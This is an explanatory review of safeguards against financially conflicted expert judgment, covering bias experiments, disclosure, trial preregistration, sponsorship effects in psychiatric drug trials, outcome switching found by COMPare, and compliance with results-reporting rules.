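# Safeguards against financially conflicted expert judgment and their measured effects

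## Conflicts of interest, types of safeguard and how an effect is measured

A person has a conflict of interest when their job is to judge something and they gain or lose money depending on the judgment. Examples are a physician who tests a drug while holding shares in its maker, and an accountant who checks the books of a company that could hire a different accountant next year. Such conflicts are common because the people who know most about a product or its risks often work for the businesses that sell it. People in medicine, psychology, finance, environmental regulation and government have tried safeguards, which are rules or arrangements intended to keep a financial stake from changing a judgment, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. The same problem now arises at AI companies, where people who own equity help decide whether a new model is safe enough to release.

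Medicine uses a slightly wider definition. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, part of a 2009 report on US medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest might be a patient's welfare or the integrity of a study. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favors to friends. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to count and regulate. Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the person gives in to the secondary interest, so pointing one out describes the person's position without accusing them of anything.

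The same chapter explains why institutions regulate a person's position rather than their motives. The lead investigator of a clinical trial decides which patients may enter, whether the drug caused a given side effect and which statistical analyses to run. Many of these decisions could reasonably go either way, and outsiders cannot see most of them. Nobody could review them all, and a review would still not reveal why the investigator made them.

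### Deliberate distortion and sincere belief

A small experiment with accountants shows how little it takes to move a judgment. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company itself had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company's supposed auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the investor's. The client was imaginary and no money changed hands. (The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that difference fell short of statistical significance.)

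An auditor might shade an opinion knowingly, to keep a client, or might come to believe it. To tell these apart, the same researchers recruited 112 members of the public to negotiate the sale of a company, with 56 of them acting as agents for a buyer or a seller. Afterwards each agent gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to the figure set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. Agents who had only been posturing would have had no reason to continue, but sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, compared with the panel's $14 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the panel's.

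Agents paid a flat fee were also biased, and the way the experimenters paid agents made no detectable difference to their private valuations. The sums were a few dollars and the groups were small, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of a shareholding worth several years' salary. It does suggest that working for one side can bias people's judgment even when the bias earns them no extra pay.

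Jason Dana, in *How Psychological Research Can Inform Policies for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest*, describes how these conflicts probably bias judgment. People tend to ask whether they can believe a claim they would like to be true, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one, so they require less evidence for the welcome claim. Warning people about this bias helps less than one would hope. In one experiment that Dana reviews, negotiators who had been taught about the bias and tested on it recognized it mostly in their opponents. In a survey of medical residents, 61% said that drug promotions did not influence their own practice, while 16% believed the same of other physicians.

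Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for professionals becoming compromised without noticing. If they are right, appeals to honesty will miss much of the problem, and so will threats of punishment, which deter only people who know they are distorting something. Safeguards would therefore also have to work on honest experts.

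### Five things a safeguard can do

A safeguard can remove the financial stake, remove the person, limit the person's discretion, add an independent judge, or disclose the stake. US rules for medical research funded by the Public Health Service contain all five. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists seven measures that a university might impose on a conflicted investigator, from public disclosure to the sale of shares. Investigators must report payments from and shares in a listed company if together they are worth more than $5,000, and any shares in an unlisted one. But the rules do not count shares that investigators at a for-profit company hold in their employer, which limits their use as a model for companies that judge their own products.

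Removing the stake means the expert sells the shares, refuses the gift or ends the consulting contract. Nobody then has to detect or prove bias. But loyalties and habits can persist after the money is gone, as the flat-fee agents showed.

Removing the person means that someone with a financial stake keeps it but takes no part in the decision. An official may step aside from a single vote (recusal), or a committee may refuse conflicted members altogether. The drawback is the loss of their expertise. The National Academies' chapter describes a scientist who holds the patent on a promising treatment and may be the best person to ensure that doctors administer it correctly in an early trial. The chapter would let such a scientist take part, as an exception.

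A rule can also limit discretion by fixing the question, the method or the standard of success before anyone knows the answer. The expert still has a financial stake and still makes the judgment, but has less room to skew it in favor of that stake. Laboratory experiments support this idea. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) asked people to recommend one of two gambles to a client and offered a 15-cent commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers who saw evidence about the quality of the gambles before they learned which one paid the commission gave more recommendations in the client's interest. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) also found that advisers were more prone to bias when they learned of their commission before evaluating the options.

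Some experts would accept such a limit voluntarily. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia attached a cost to the choice, 30% of advisers paid to see the evidence first, but 41% paid to see the commission first. The advisers who preferred to see the evidence first also tended to behave better in a separate test of morals, so an optional safeguard of this kind may attract the people who need it least.

An independent judge is someone without a financial stake in a decision who reviews it or takes it over. In a clinical trial, this may be a committee that sees the results as they come in and advises whether to continue. This safeguard works only if the judge is independent, which depends largely on who appoints and pays them.

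Disclosure reveals a conflict but does not remove it. Institutions need it internally because they cannot manage a conflict they don't know about. It protects the public less well, since readers learn that the advice may be skewed but not whether it is or by how much. Disclosure can also backfire. *The Business of Medicine*, a page on the researcher Sunita Sah's website, summarizes six experiments in which disclosure could lower people's trust in advice yet make them more likely to follow it. The National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, from the same 2009 report, treats disclosure as essential but insufficient.

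### Measuring bias when nobody knows the right answer

People consult experts on questions whose answers are not obvious, which makes the experts' bias hard to measure. Researchers can rarely check a safety judgment or a stock rating against a known correct answer. They have three main ways to get around this problem.

Researchers can put the same question to experts with and without the conflict. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* reports an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with a gap between the groups of up to 0.85 standard deviations, depending on the measure. The researchers could measure this gap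 without knowing how dangerous any offender was. They also assigned the sides themselves, whereas a lawyer in a real case can look for an expert who already leans the right way. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, participants who were shown their scores afterwards still tended to think that other kinds of experts were the ones vulnerable to bias.

Outside the laboratory, researchers compare groups that already exist, such as drug trials with and without manufacturer funding (the sponsorship effect) or stock analysts whose employers do and don't do banking business with the companies they rate (affiliation bias). A gap between two such groups still does not show which one is wrong, and both may be, as both sets of agents were in the company sale.

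Another method is to check for bunching at a threshold. Scientific results conventionally count as statistically significant when their p-value is below 0.05. Nothing in nature changes at 0.05, so across many studies, about as many results should fall just below it as just above it. Suppose 60 studies report values between 0.04 and 0.05, and only 30 report values between 0.05 and 0.06. Something has probably moved results across the threshold or kept others from being published. The method requires no second opinion and works on old records. However, it cannot identify which of the 60 results are suspect, and bunching sometimes has an innocent cause. For example, a factory may really cut its emissions to just under a legal limit and stop there.

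The most direct check is to have someone without a stake redo the work. The eight professors did this in the company sale, and their figure showed that the two sets of agents had erred in opposite directions. The US research rule requires a version of this check when a university discovers a conflict it had failed to identify or manage in time. Within 120 days of finding the lapse, the university must complete a review of whether the conflict biased the study's design, conduct or reporting. Rechecking is expensive, and the second team makes mistakes of its own. For some decisions, rechecking also comes too late, because even competent reviewers may not recognize a bad judgment until it has caused harm.

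### Crediting a change to a rule

Suppose one of these methods finds a bias, and a regulator then introduces a rule against it. The effect of the rule is the difference between the bias that remains and the bias there would have been without the rule. Nobody can observe the bias without the rule, so difference-in-differences estimates the effect by comparing the change in a group the rule covers with the change in a similar group it does not cover.

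In a hypothetical example, analysts rate companies on a five-point scale. The "optimism gap" is how much higher conflicted analysts rate a company than unconflicted analysts do. A new rule covers only some of the firms that employ the conflicted analysts.

| Optimism gap (invented) | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firms | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Other firms | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

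The gap fell by 0.20 points at firms subject to the rule. It also fell by 0.05 points at firms not subject to it, perhaps because market conditions had changed or press attention had increased. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly include that 0.05 in the rule's effect. Subtracting it gives an estimated effect of (0.05 − 0.25) − (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.15 points.

This arithmetic depends on the assumption that the gap at covered firms would also have fallen by 0.05 without the rule. Researchers usually check whether the two groups had been moving together in earlier years. If they had, the assumption is more believable, though not proven. The estimate of 0.15 is too low if the other firms copied the rule voluntarily, and probably too high if prosecutors were pursuing the covered firms at the same time.

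### Where measurements go wrong

That last possibility is common, because rules against conflicts tend to follow scandals, and a scandal changes behavior by itself. The auditors in the experiment had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them. They rejected the proposed accounting nearly three quarters of the time, whereas real audits overwhelmingly end in approval. This was partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen aggressive accounting, but they thought heightened suspicion also contributed. Anyone studying a rule introduced in those months could easily have attributed to it caution that came from the scandal.

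Conflicted experts may also be better informed. A company's own scientist who rates its product more highly than outsiders do may be biased or may have seen data that they haven't, and a simple comparison of the two groups can't separate these explanations. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding who has the conflict of interest. Researchers studying existing groups have to look for later evidence of who was right, and without it the size of the bias remains uncertain.

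Many evaluations measure compliance because it is much easier to count than bias. By early 2009 the American Medical Student Association had given medical schools' conflict policies 9 A's, 19 B's and 44 F's. Of the F's, 26 went to schools that had refused to submit a policy or never replied. The other grades depended on what the policies contained, so a school could have earned an A without any change in prescribing. The National Academies found few studies that compared such policies and even less information about their effects.

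Even a real change in behavior may not be an improvement. In the company sale, about half of the agents on a flat fee endorsed their client's valuation without changes, compared with 17% of agents who hoped the client would give them future business. But two thirds of the revisions these hopeful agents suggested pushed the client toward a more extreme figure, so their lower endorsement rate did not show that they were more independent.

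Experts with a real conflict of interest sometimes give bad advice mostly for other reasons, such as mistaken beliefs. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied Canadian advisers who earned commissions and whose clients held expensive, poorly diversified portfolios. The advisers typically invested their own money the same way, with similarly poor net returns of about −3% a year, and continued to do so after leaving the industry. An earlier version of the paper, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), did find some trades that served only the adviser. A ban on commissions might well have stopped those trades, but most of the advisers would probably have kept recommending the same expensive funds because they believed in them.

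## Registering clinical trials before they start

A company that tests its own drug can decide, once results start coming in, which measurement to emphasize, which statistical analysis to run and whether to publish at all. Trial registration works as a safeguard only by removing some of these choices. The sponsor, which is the company or institution that pays for a trial and is responsible for it, enters the trial's design and main outcomes in a public registry. Registration before the first patient enrolls is called prospective registration, or preregistration.

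### What a sponsor must enter, and when

The largest registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. According to *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, by the economists Decker and Ottaviani (2023), an entry gives the trial's title, design, timeline, primary outcomes, eligibility rules, sponsor and sites. A primary outcome is a measurement by which the trial will succeed or fail, such as the share of patients whose depression score halves within eight weeks. Sponsors do not have to file a full plan for the statistical analysis, and few do. They can also revise the entry at any time. The registry keeps the earlier versions, but visitors see the latest one first.

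Medical journals gave sponsors a strong reason to register trials. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would publish only trials registered at or before the start of enrollment. The rule covered trials that began on or after July 1, 2005, and researchers with older trials had until September 13 of that year to register them. Exclusion from the main journals hurts sponsors commercially as well as academically, because sales representatives cite published trials when promoting drugs to doctors.

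Congress followed in 2007 with Section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which had a compliance date of April 2017. It generally covers trials of products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, except the earliest, small-scale ones. The sponsor or lead investigator must register the trial within 21 days after the first participant enrolls, a delay the editors' rule does not allow. They must also post the results within 12 months of collecting the last data on a primary outcome, although the government has rarely acted against those who don't.

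### Why registration should reduce bias

P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach statistical significance. A drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one outcome, because the conventional 5% threshold covers errors in both directions. Even honest researchers who measure ten unrelated outcomes and choose among them afterwards have about a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of finding at least one that significantly favors the drug. Naming a single outcome in advance keeps the chance at 2.5%.

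Registration should also make trials harder to hide. Publication bias is the tendency for favorable results to be published more often than unfavorable ones. If a company runs four trials and publishes only the best, journal readers see one success. The registry lets them see that three other trials are missing, though not what those trials found. Cancer researchers adopted registration early, yet *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (Rasmussen, Lee and Bero, 2009) reports that most registered cancer trials were still unpublished.

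The sponsor still chooses the trial's design, so a company can openly register a plan to test its drug against a weak competitor.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, became much less likely to find a benefit around the time registration began. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 of these trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

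Some details fit the idea that registration stopped investigators from choosing their outcomes afterwards. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant improvement in a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to treat those measures as primary, nearly half of the later trials might have counted as successes, not far from the earlier rate.

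Kaplan and Irvin could also rule out some other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later drugs were not tested against stronger competitors. Unpublished trials cannot explain much either, because the agency had found that 97% of trials this expensive were published.

Changes other than registration could also explain the difference between the earlier and later trials. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The agency was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals were tightening their reporting standards in the same years. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow causal conclusions, and the small sample of 55 trials and the lack of a comparison group support that caution.

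In Kaplan and Irvin's table, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so many of their investigators probably registered after the trial had begun. They may have fixed their outcomes early in some other document, but then the registry did not constrain them.

Even if registration caused the whole decline, we could infer little from it about commercial stakes, because the trials were publicly funded. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but the 30 earlier papers disclosed such support too unevenly for a comparison, and only one of them reported the investigators' own financial ties to industry. The investigators had careers to advance and theories to defend, which may be enough to produce p-hacking. Testing whether registration reduces bias from financial interests would require measuring that bias first.

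### The same drugs under different funders

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next decade and a half funded trials comparing it with Prozac, the best-selling drug of its rival Eli Lilly. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All 17 trials compared the same two drugs, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

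The example comes from *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). Oostrom looked for the same pattern across antidepressants and antipsychotics. Her main analysis covers 509 published trials with 1,215 arms, which are groups of patients assigned to the same treatment. She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of its authors or had certain other ties to it, including ties the authors had only declared as conflicts of interest.

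Earlier researchers had compared industry trials with other trials in general. That comparison misleads, because companies tend to fund more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors, and Oostrom found evidence of both. She therefore compared trials only when they tested the same pair of treatments. Her figures for the antidepressant paroxetine show how this works:

| Share of patients who responded | Paroxetine | Placebo | Gap |
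|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine arm sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine arm not sponsored | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The difference between the two gaps, 14 percentage points, is the sponsorship effect for this pair. To combine all the pairs, Oostrom estimated the equation

y = α + β·Sponsor + γ·X + G + ε

Here y is a drug's measured efficacy relative to the placebo, or to the weakest arm if the trial had no placebo. Sponsor equals 1 for a sponsored arm and 0 otherwise, X holds the period of publication and the type of rating scale, and ε is the error term. The term G gives each drug in each pair its own baseline, so β measures only differences between trials of the same pair.

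Oostrom estimates the sponsorship effect, β, at 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The average arm had a relative efficacy of 0.35, so the effect is about half the advantage reported in a typical trial. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in their trial, where the average likelihood was 39%.

The estimate depends somewhat on the method. Giving more weight to larger trials reduces it to 0.10, and accounting for how long a drug had been on the market reduces it to 0.14. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It rises to 0.25 for drug pairs whose trials all had industry funding, so that rival companies were often on opposite sides.

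### Missing trials and the sponsorship effect

A company could get better results by designing its trials differently or by publishing them selectively. Oostrom found little sign of differences in design. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair had similar doses, lengths and numbers of patients, and adjusting for such characteristics left the effect at 0.16. Less visible choices, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could still have contributed.

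There was clearer evidence of selective publication. Oostrom used data on 77 unpublished trials to see which results companies had kept out of journals. Among sponsored arms, a one-standard-deviation increase in efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. The increase among unsponsored arms was 3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Adding each of those 77 trials once reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%, but many more trials were probably missing. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23%, or about one in four, had results in Oostrom's data. If each known unpublished trial were counted four times, the effect would fall by about half. If three trials were missing for every trial in the whole sample, and they resembled the known unpublished ones, it would fall by about 90%. The range is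 wide, and Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. It still suggests that companies created much of the bias by withholding whole trials, which running the published trials more carefully would not correct.

This makes registration a natural remedy to test. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a reduction of 0.155. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 0.02 to 0.29, so the effect almost certainly shrank, but by an uncertain amount.

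Oostrom also found a sponsorship effect of 0.19 in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones. The difference is large, but only 12% of the sample was ever registered, and the result is significant only at the 10% level.

Oostrom concludes that registration may be effective, but that these data cannot separate its effect from that of the other reforms. Congress passed the law on reporting results two years after the editors' rule, attitudes toward secrecy were changing, and the sponsorship effect kept falling after 2007. Registered trials also took place about ten years later than unregistered ones on average, so comparing the two groups partly repeats the first comparison, between earlier and later trials.

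In her figures, the trials whose results were mostly missing had registered after the editors' rule took effect. If missing results caused the bias, it should have persisted, yet it fell. Companies may have become less selective about which trials they published, perhaps because the registry made obvious selectivity risky. Or something other than registration may have reduced the bias.

### A jump at the 5% threshold

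Decker and Ottaviani looked for bunching among the results that sponsors did report. They used 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 pre-approval drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. They counted the 3,604 trials registered by their start date as preregistered. The other 1,206 were registered late.

P-values are awkward for this purpose because they crowd toward zero, and their distribution is already falling steeply around 0.05. Decker and Ottaviani therefore converted each one to a z-score, which measures how far a result lies from no effect in units of its standard error. The formula is

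z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2)

where Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the area lies. For p = 0.05, half of p is 0.025, and 2.5% of the curve lies below −1.96, so z = 1.96. A p-value of 0.04 becomes 2.05 and one of 0.06 becomes 1.88. Stronger results have higher z-scores, and without manipulation or selective reporting their distribution should pass smoothly through 1.96.

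In the late-registered trials, the estimated density of results for primary outcomes was 54% higher just above a z-statistic of 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, than just below it. Decker and Ottaviani found no significant jump in the preregistered trials. They also found none among 54,337 results for secondary outcomes, whether or not the trial had preregistered. Regulators and journals do not usually judge a trial by its secondary outcomes, so researchers have little reason to push those results over the threshold. The jump came mainly from trials that registered after more than a tenth of their duration had passed, when there was more opportunity to see which way the results were going.

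Careful researchers may be more likely to register on time. For example, preregistered trials more often had an independent committee monitoring their data (57% against 46%). To deal with this, Decker and Ottaviani calculated the share of significant results among z-scores close to 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance. Within 0.2 of the threshold, 63% of results from late-registered trials were significant, and the share was 8.6 percentage points lower in preregistered trials. Adjusting for monitoring committees, blinding and other signs of good practice barely changed the difference.

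They then compared trials by the same sponsor, which should cancel out whatever is constant about a company's honesty or its finances. The difference grew slightly, to 9.9 points, but with so few trials per sponsor it was significant only at the 10% level. It also depends heavily on the width of the window:

| Distance from 1.96 | Preregistered minus late, all trials | Same comparison within sponsors |
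|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −6.8 points | −0.2 points |
| 0.15 | −9.0 | −10.3 |
| 0.20 | −8.6 | −9.9 |
| 0.25 | −6.8 | −5.9 |
| 0.30 | −4.6 | −3.5 |
| 0.40 | −4.2 | −2.3 |

Decker and Ottaviani chose 0.20 for their main analysis. They expect the difference to fade in wider windows, where real differences between drugs matter more than manipulation at the threshold. That does not explain why the within-sponsor difference nearly vanishes in the narrower 0.10 window, although the sample there is small enough that chance could explain it. The jump is fairly convincing evidence that something went wrong in late-registered trials, but there is much weaker evidence that registering on time would have changed the same sponsor's behavior.

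The test also leaves out most trials, because only 9.5% of those eligible reported an exact p-value for a primary outcome. These trials tended to be larger and better designed than the rest. Unreported trials add nothing to the distribution, so the curve could be smooth even if companies were withholding failed trials, the main problem Oostrom identified.

*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same registry, found no sign of widespread manipulation overall. Phase III trials, the large ones that usually precede approval, did contain a suspiciously high number of successes. But companies tend to drop drugs that do badly in the smaller phase II trials, so the drugs that reach phase III should do well, and this selection explained much of the excess. It could not fully explain the results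 of smaller firms, whose phase III trials also showed a jump at the threshold for statistical significance. A small firm's value may depend mostly on one drug, which would fit a financial explanation, but the jump alone cannot establish a motive.

### Studies that found little or no effect

If registration restrains researchers, registered trials should report positive results less often. Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, which covered 1,122 randomized trials published in December 2012 across all areas of medicine. They found positive results in 52.1% of registered trials and 60.9% of unregistered ones. After adjustment for sample size, funding and some design features, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). The researchers considered this little evidence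 of a difference.

Trials registered prospectively had positive results 52.3% of the time, compared with 52.0% for trials registered late. This similarity is stronger evidence against an effect of registration than the average is. Late registration cannot constrain researchers in advance, so if both groups differ equally from unregistered trials, the likelier explanation is that more careful researchers tend to register their trials.

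Among trials without industry funding, 46% of registered trials were positive, compared with 62% of unregistered ones. Among industry-funded trials, the shares were nearly identical, at 53.5% and 53.8%. One would hope for the opposite pattern from a safeguard against commercial bias, with the larger difference among industry-funded trials. However, only 65 of the industry-funded trials were unregistered, and the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a 21% reduction in positive results to a 36% increase.

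Odutayo and colleagues also used a cruder measure than Oostrom. They counted successes across unrelated drugs and diseases, whereas she compared trials of the same pair of treatments and measured the size of the sponsor's advantage. Registration could shrink that advantage without changing how many trials reach statistical significance at the 5% level. Her estimate is therefore more relevant to financial conflicts, even though it covers only psychiatric drugs.

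Other comparisons point in the same direction as the overall average. In journals of US medical specialty societies, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favorable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and in 64% of registered ones. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, used Cochrane reviews, which pool the trials of a given treatment, and found a tendency toward larger benefits in trials registered late or not at all. Neither comparison can separate the effect of registration from differences between researchers who register their trials and those who don't.

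Fang, Gordon and Humphreys tested the editors' rule directly in a 2015 working paper and found no evidence that it had affected publication bias, according to Decker and Ottaviani. Humphreys, a political scientist, had announced the test in *A New Year puzzle from Macartan Humphreys* (2014), a post on a statistics blog in which he called the case for registration a good argument. The finding need not contradict Oostrom's, since a rule could reduce the advantage of sponsored drugs while journals and authors went on favoring significant results in general. But it does make it harder to credit the editors' rule with the whole decline she measured.

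Incomplete registry entries may explain some of these disappointing results. Odutayo and colleagues point out that an entry may omit when researchers will measure an outcome or how they will analyze it, which leaves room for p-hacking even in a trial registered on time. Decker and Ottaviani cite similar evidence from economics, where Brodeur and colleagues found that registration alone made no difference to bunching in leading journals, while experiments with a complete analysis plan showed less of it.

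## Switched outcomes and missing results in registered trials

A sponsor can register a trial and still avoid most of the limits registration is meant to impose, either by outcome switching (reporting different main outcomes from those registered without disclosing the change) or by reporting no results at all. Both can be detected because the registry keeps the original entry, but only if someone checks it.

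### One trial from registry to article

In 2015 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a trial of sofosbuvir-velpatasvir, a drug combination for hepatitis C. The investigators had registered two primary outcomes, one of which was the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared the registered outcomes with the article. Some of what they found:

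| Registered outcome | What the article reported |
|---|---|
| Patients stopping because of side effects (primary) | The number, but as a secondary outcome |
| No measurable virus four weeks after treatment ended | Nothing at that date, only at week 4 of the 12-week treatment |
| No measurable virus during treatment, up to week 8 | Weeks 2 and 4 only |
| Change in the amount of virus since the start | The starting average, but no later average to compare it with |
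| Patients in whom the treatment failed | As registered |

The journal's editors told reporters that the article reported the second of these results, but they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

Only one of 624 patients stopped treatment because of side effects. A sponsor would have been happy to report that result as the primary outcome, so removing it as the primary outcome probably misled nobody about the drug's safety. But someone who read only the article could not have distinguished this change from one that made a failed trial look successful.

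### How often outcomes change

*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009), an early study of switched outcomes, examined 323 published trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Investigators had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended in only 147 of them. In 46 of those (31%), the article's primary outcomes differed from the registered ones. Mathieu and colleagues could assess whether the change favored a statistically significant result in 23 of the 46, and it did in 19.

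A 2015 review of 27 such studies, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, also found discrepancies in a median of 31% of trials. In the eight studies that examined the direction of the changes, switching favored significant results in about half the trials.

COMPare, a project based at the University of Oxford, checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow authors to change their outcomes if the article declares and explains the change.

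For each trial, one COMPare researcher listed the outcomes that the investigators had set before starting, using a public protocol from before the trial if one existed and otherwise the registry entry from that time. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for each outcome. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. This took one to seven hours per trial. If an article declared a change to an outcome, COMPare counted that outcome as correctly reported.

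The investigators had specified 97 primary outcomes, and the articles correctly reported 74 of them (76%). Thirteen of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome altogether. The articles reported 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
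|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The *BMJ* and *Annals* figures come from too few trials to rank those journals. The missing primary outcomes are harder to dispute than the count of new outcomes, which depends on a strict reading of CONSORT that treats each date of measurement as a separate outcome. In one *BMJ* trial, COMPare counted 21 new outcomes because the researchers had measured depression and anxiety on several dates they had not specified in advance. The researchers objected that this exaggerated the amount of switching. Their objection to the total is reasonable, but choosing among several dates is also an easy way to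 p-hack.

COMPare shows how loosely researchers followed their plans, but not how much of this had a financial cause. The team did not test whether the changes made treatments look better, and did not discuss anyone's motives in its letters.

### How editors and authors answered

The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials with discrepancies. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments, but it formally corrected one trial.

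*JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they lacked the space to report every outcome. This is a weak defense, since the average article in the sample reported more than five new ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also said it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the registry and protocol, but this can take up to seven hours and few readers will do it.

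The *Annals* editors argued more convincingly that registry entries are often vague or out of date and that a trial's first plan can be wrong. Pre-specification, they wrote, "is not an altar at which to worship." They preferred to rely on the protocol. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so readers had only the registry to rely on. CONSORT would also have allowed the changes if the authors had declared them. COMPare's researchers followed this rule when they added two outcomes to their own study and declared the additions.

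In a second paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed replies from 20 author teams. Some authors wrote that trials are hard work, or that they had not meant to manipulate anything. One team said it had promised in its article to publish the missing cost results later, but COMPare could not find the promise.

The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, argued that they had fixed their trial's outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, they could not have picked outcomes to suit the results, which matters more scientifically than the date on a registry entry. But readers had to trust them about the timing. ClinicalTrials.gov listed different outcomes for the trial in February and July 2015, and neither list matched the protocol dated June of that year.

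Checking that a trial is registered, as the editors' 2005 rule requires, takes a minute, but comparing its reported outcomes with the registered ones takes hours. The journals enforced registration much more consistently than they enforced agreement between the two sets of outcomes.

### Results that never appear

The one-year US deadline for posting results applies whether or not a journal publishes the trial. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) explains that a sponsor can delay posting for up to two more years while a product awaits approval, and can request an extension for good cause.

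*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had posted results for 63.8% of the 4,209 trials that were due to report, and had done so on time for 40.9%. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, so a financial stake cannot be the only reason for missing results. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford tracks individual trials on its website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* because, according to the site, the FDA does not publicly track compliance.

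The FDA reported in April 2026 that it had found no submitted results for 29.6% of the trials it considered highly likely to fall under the law. On March 30, it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

The 29.6% is not necessarily an improvement on 2020, when about 36% of trials had no results. King & Spalding note that the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined, and the two sets of trials may differ. The figure also leaves out trials whose sponsors reported late, so the share that missed the deadline is presumably higher.

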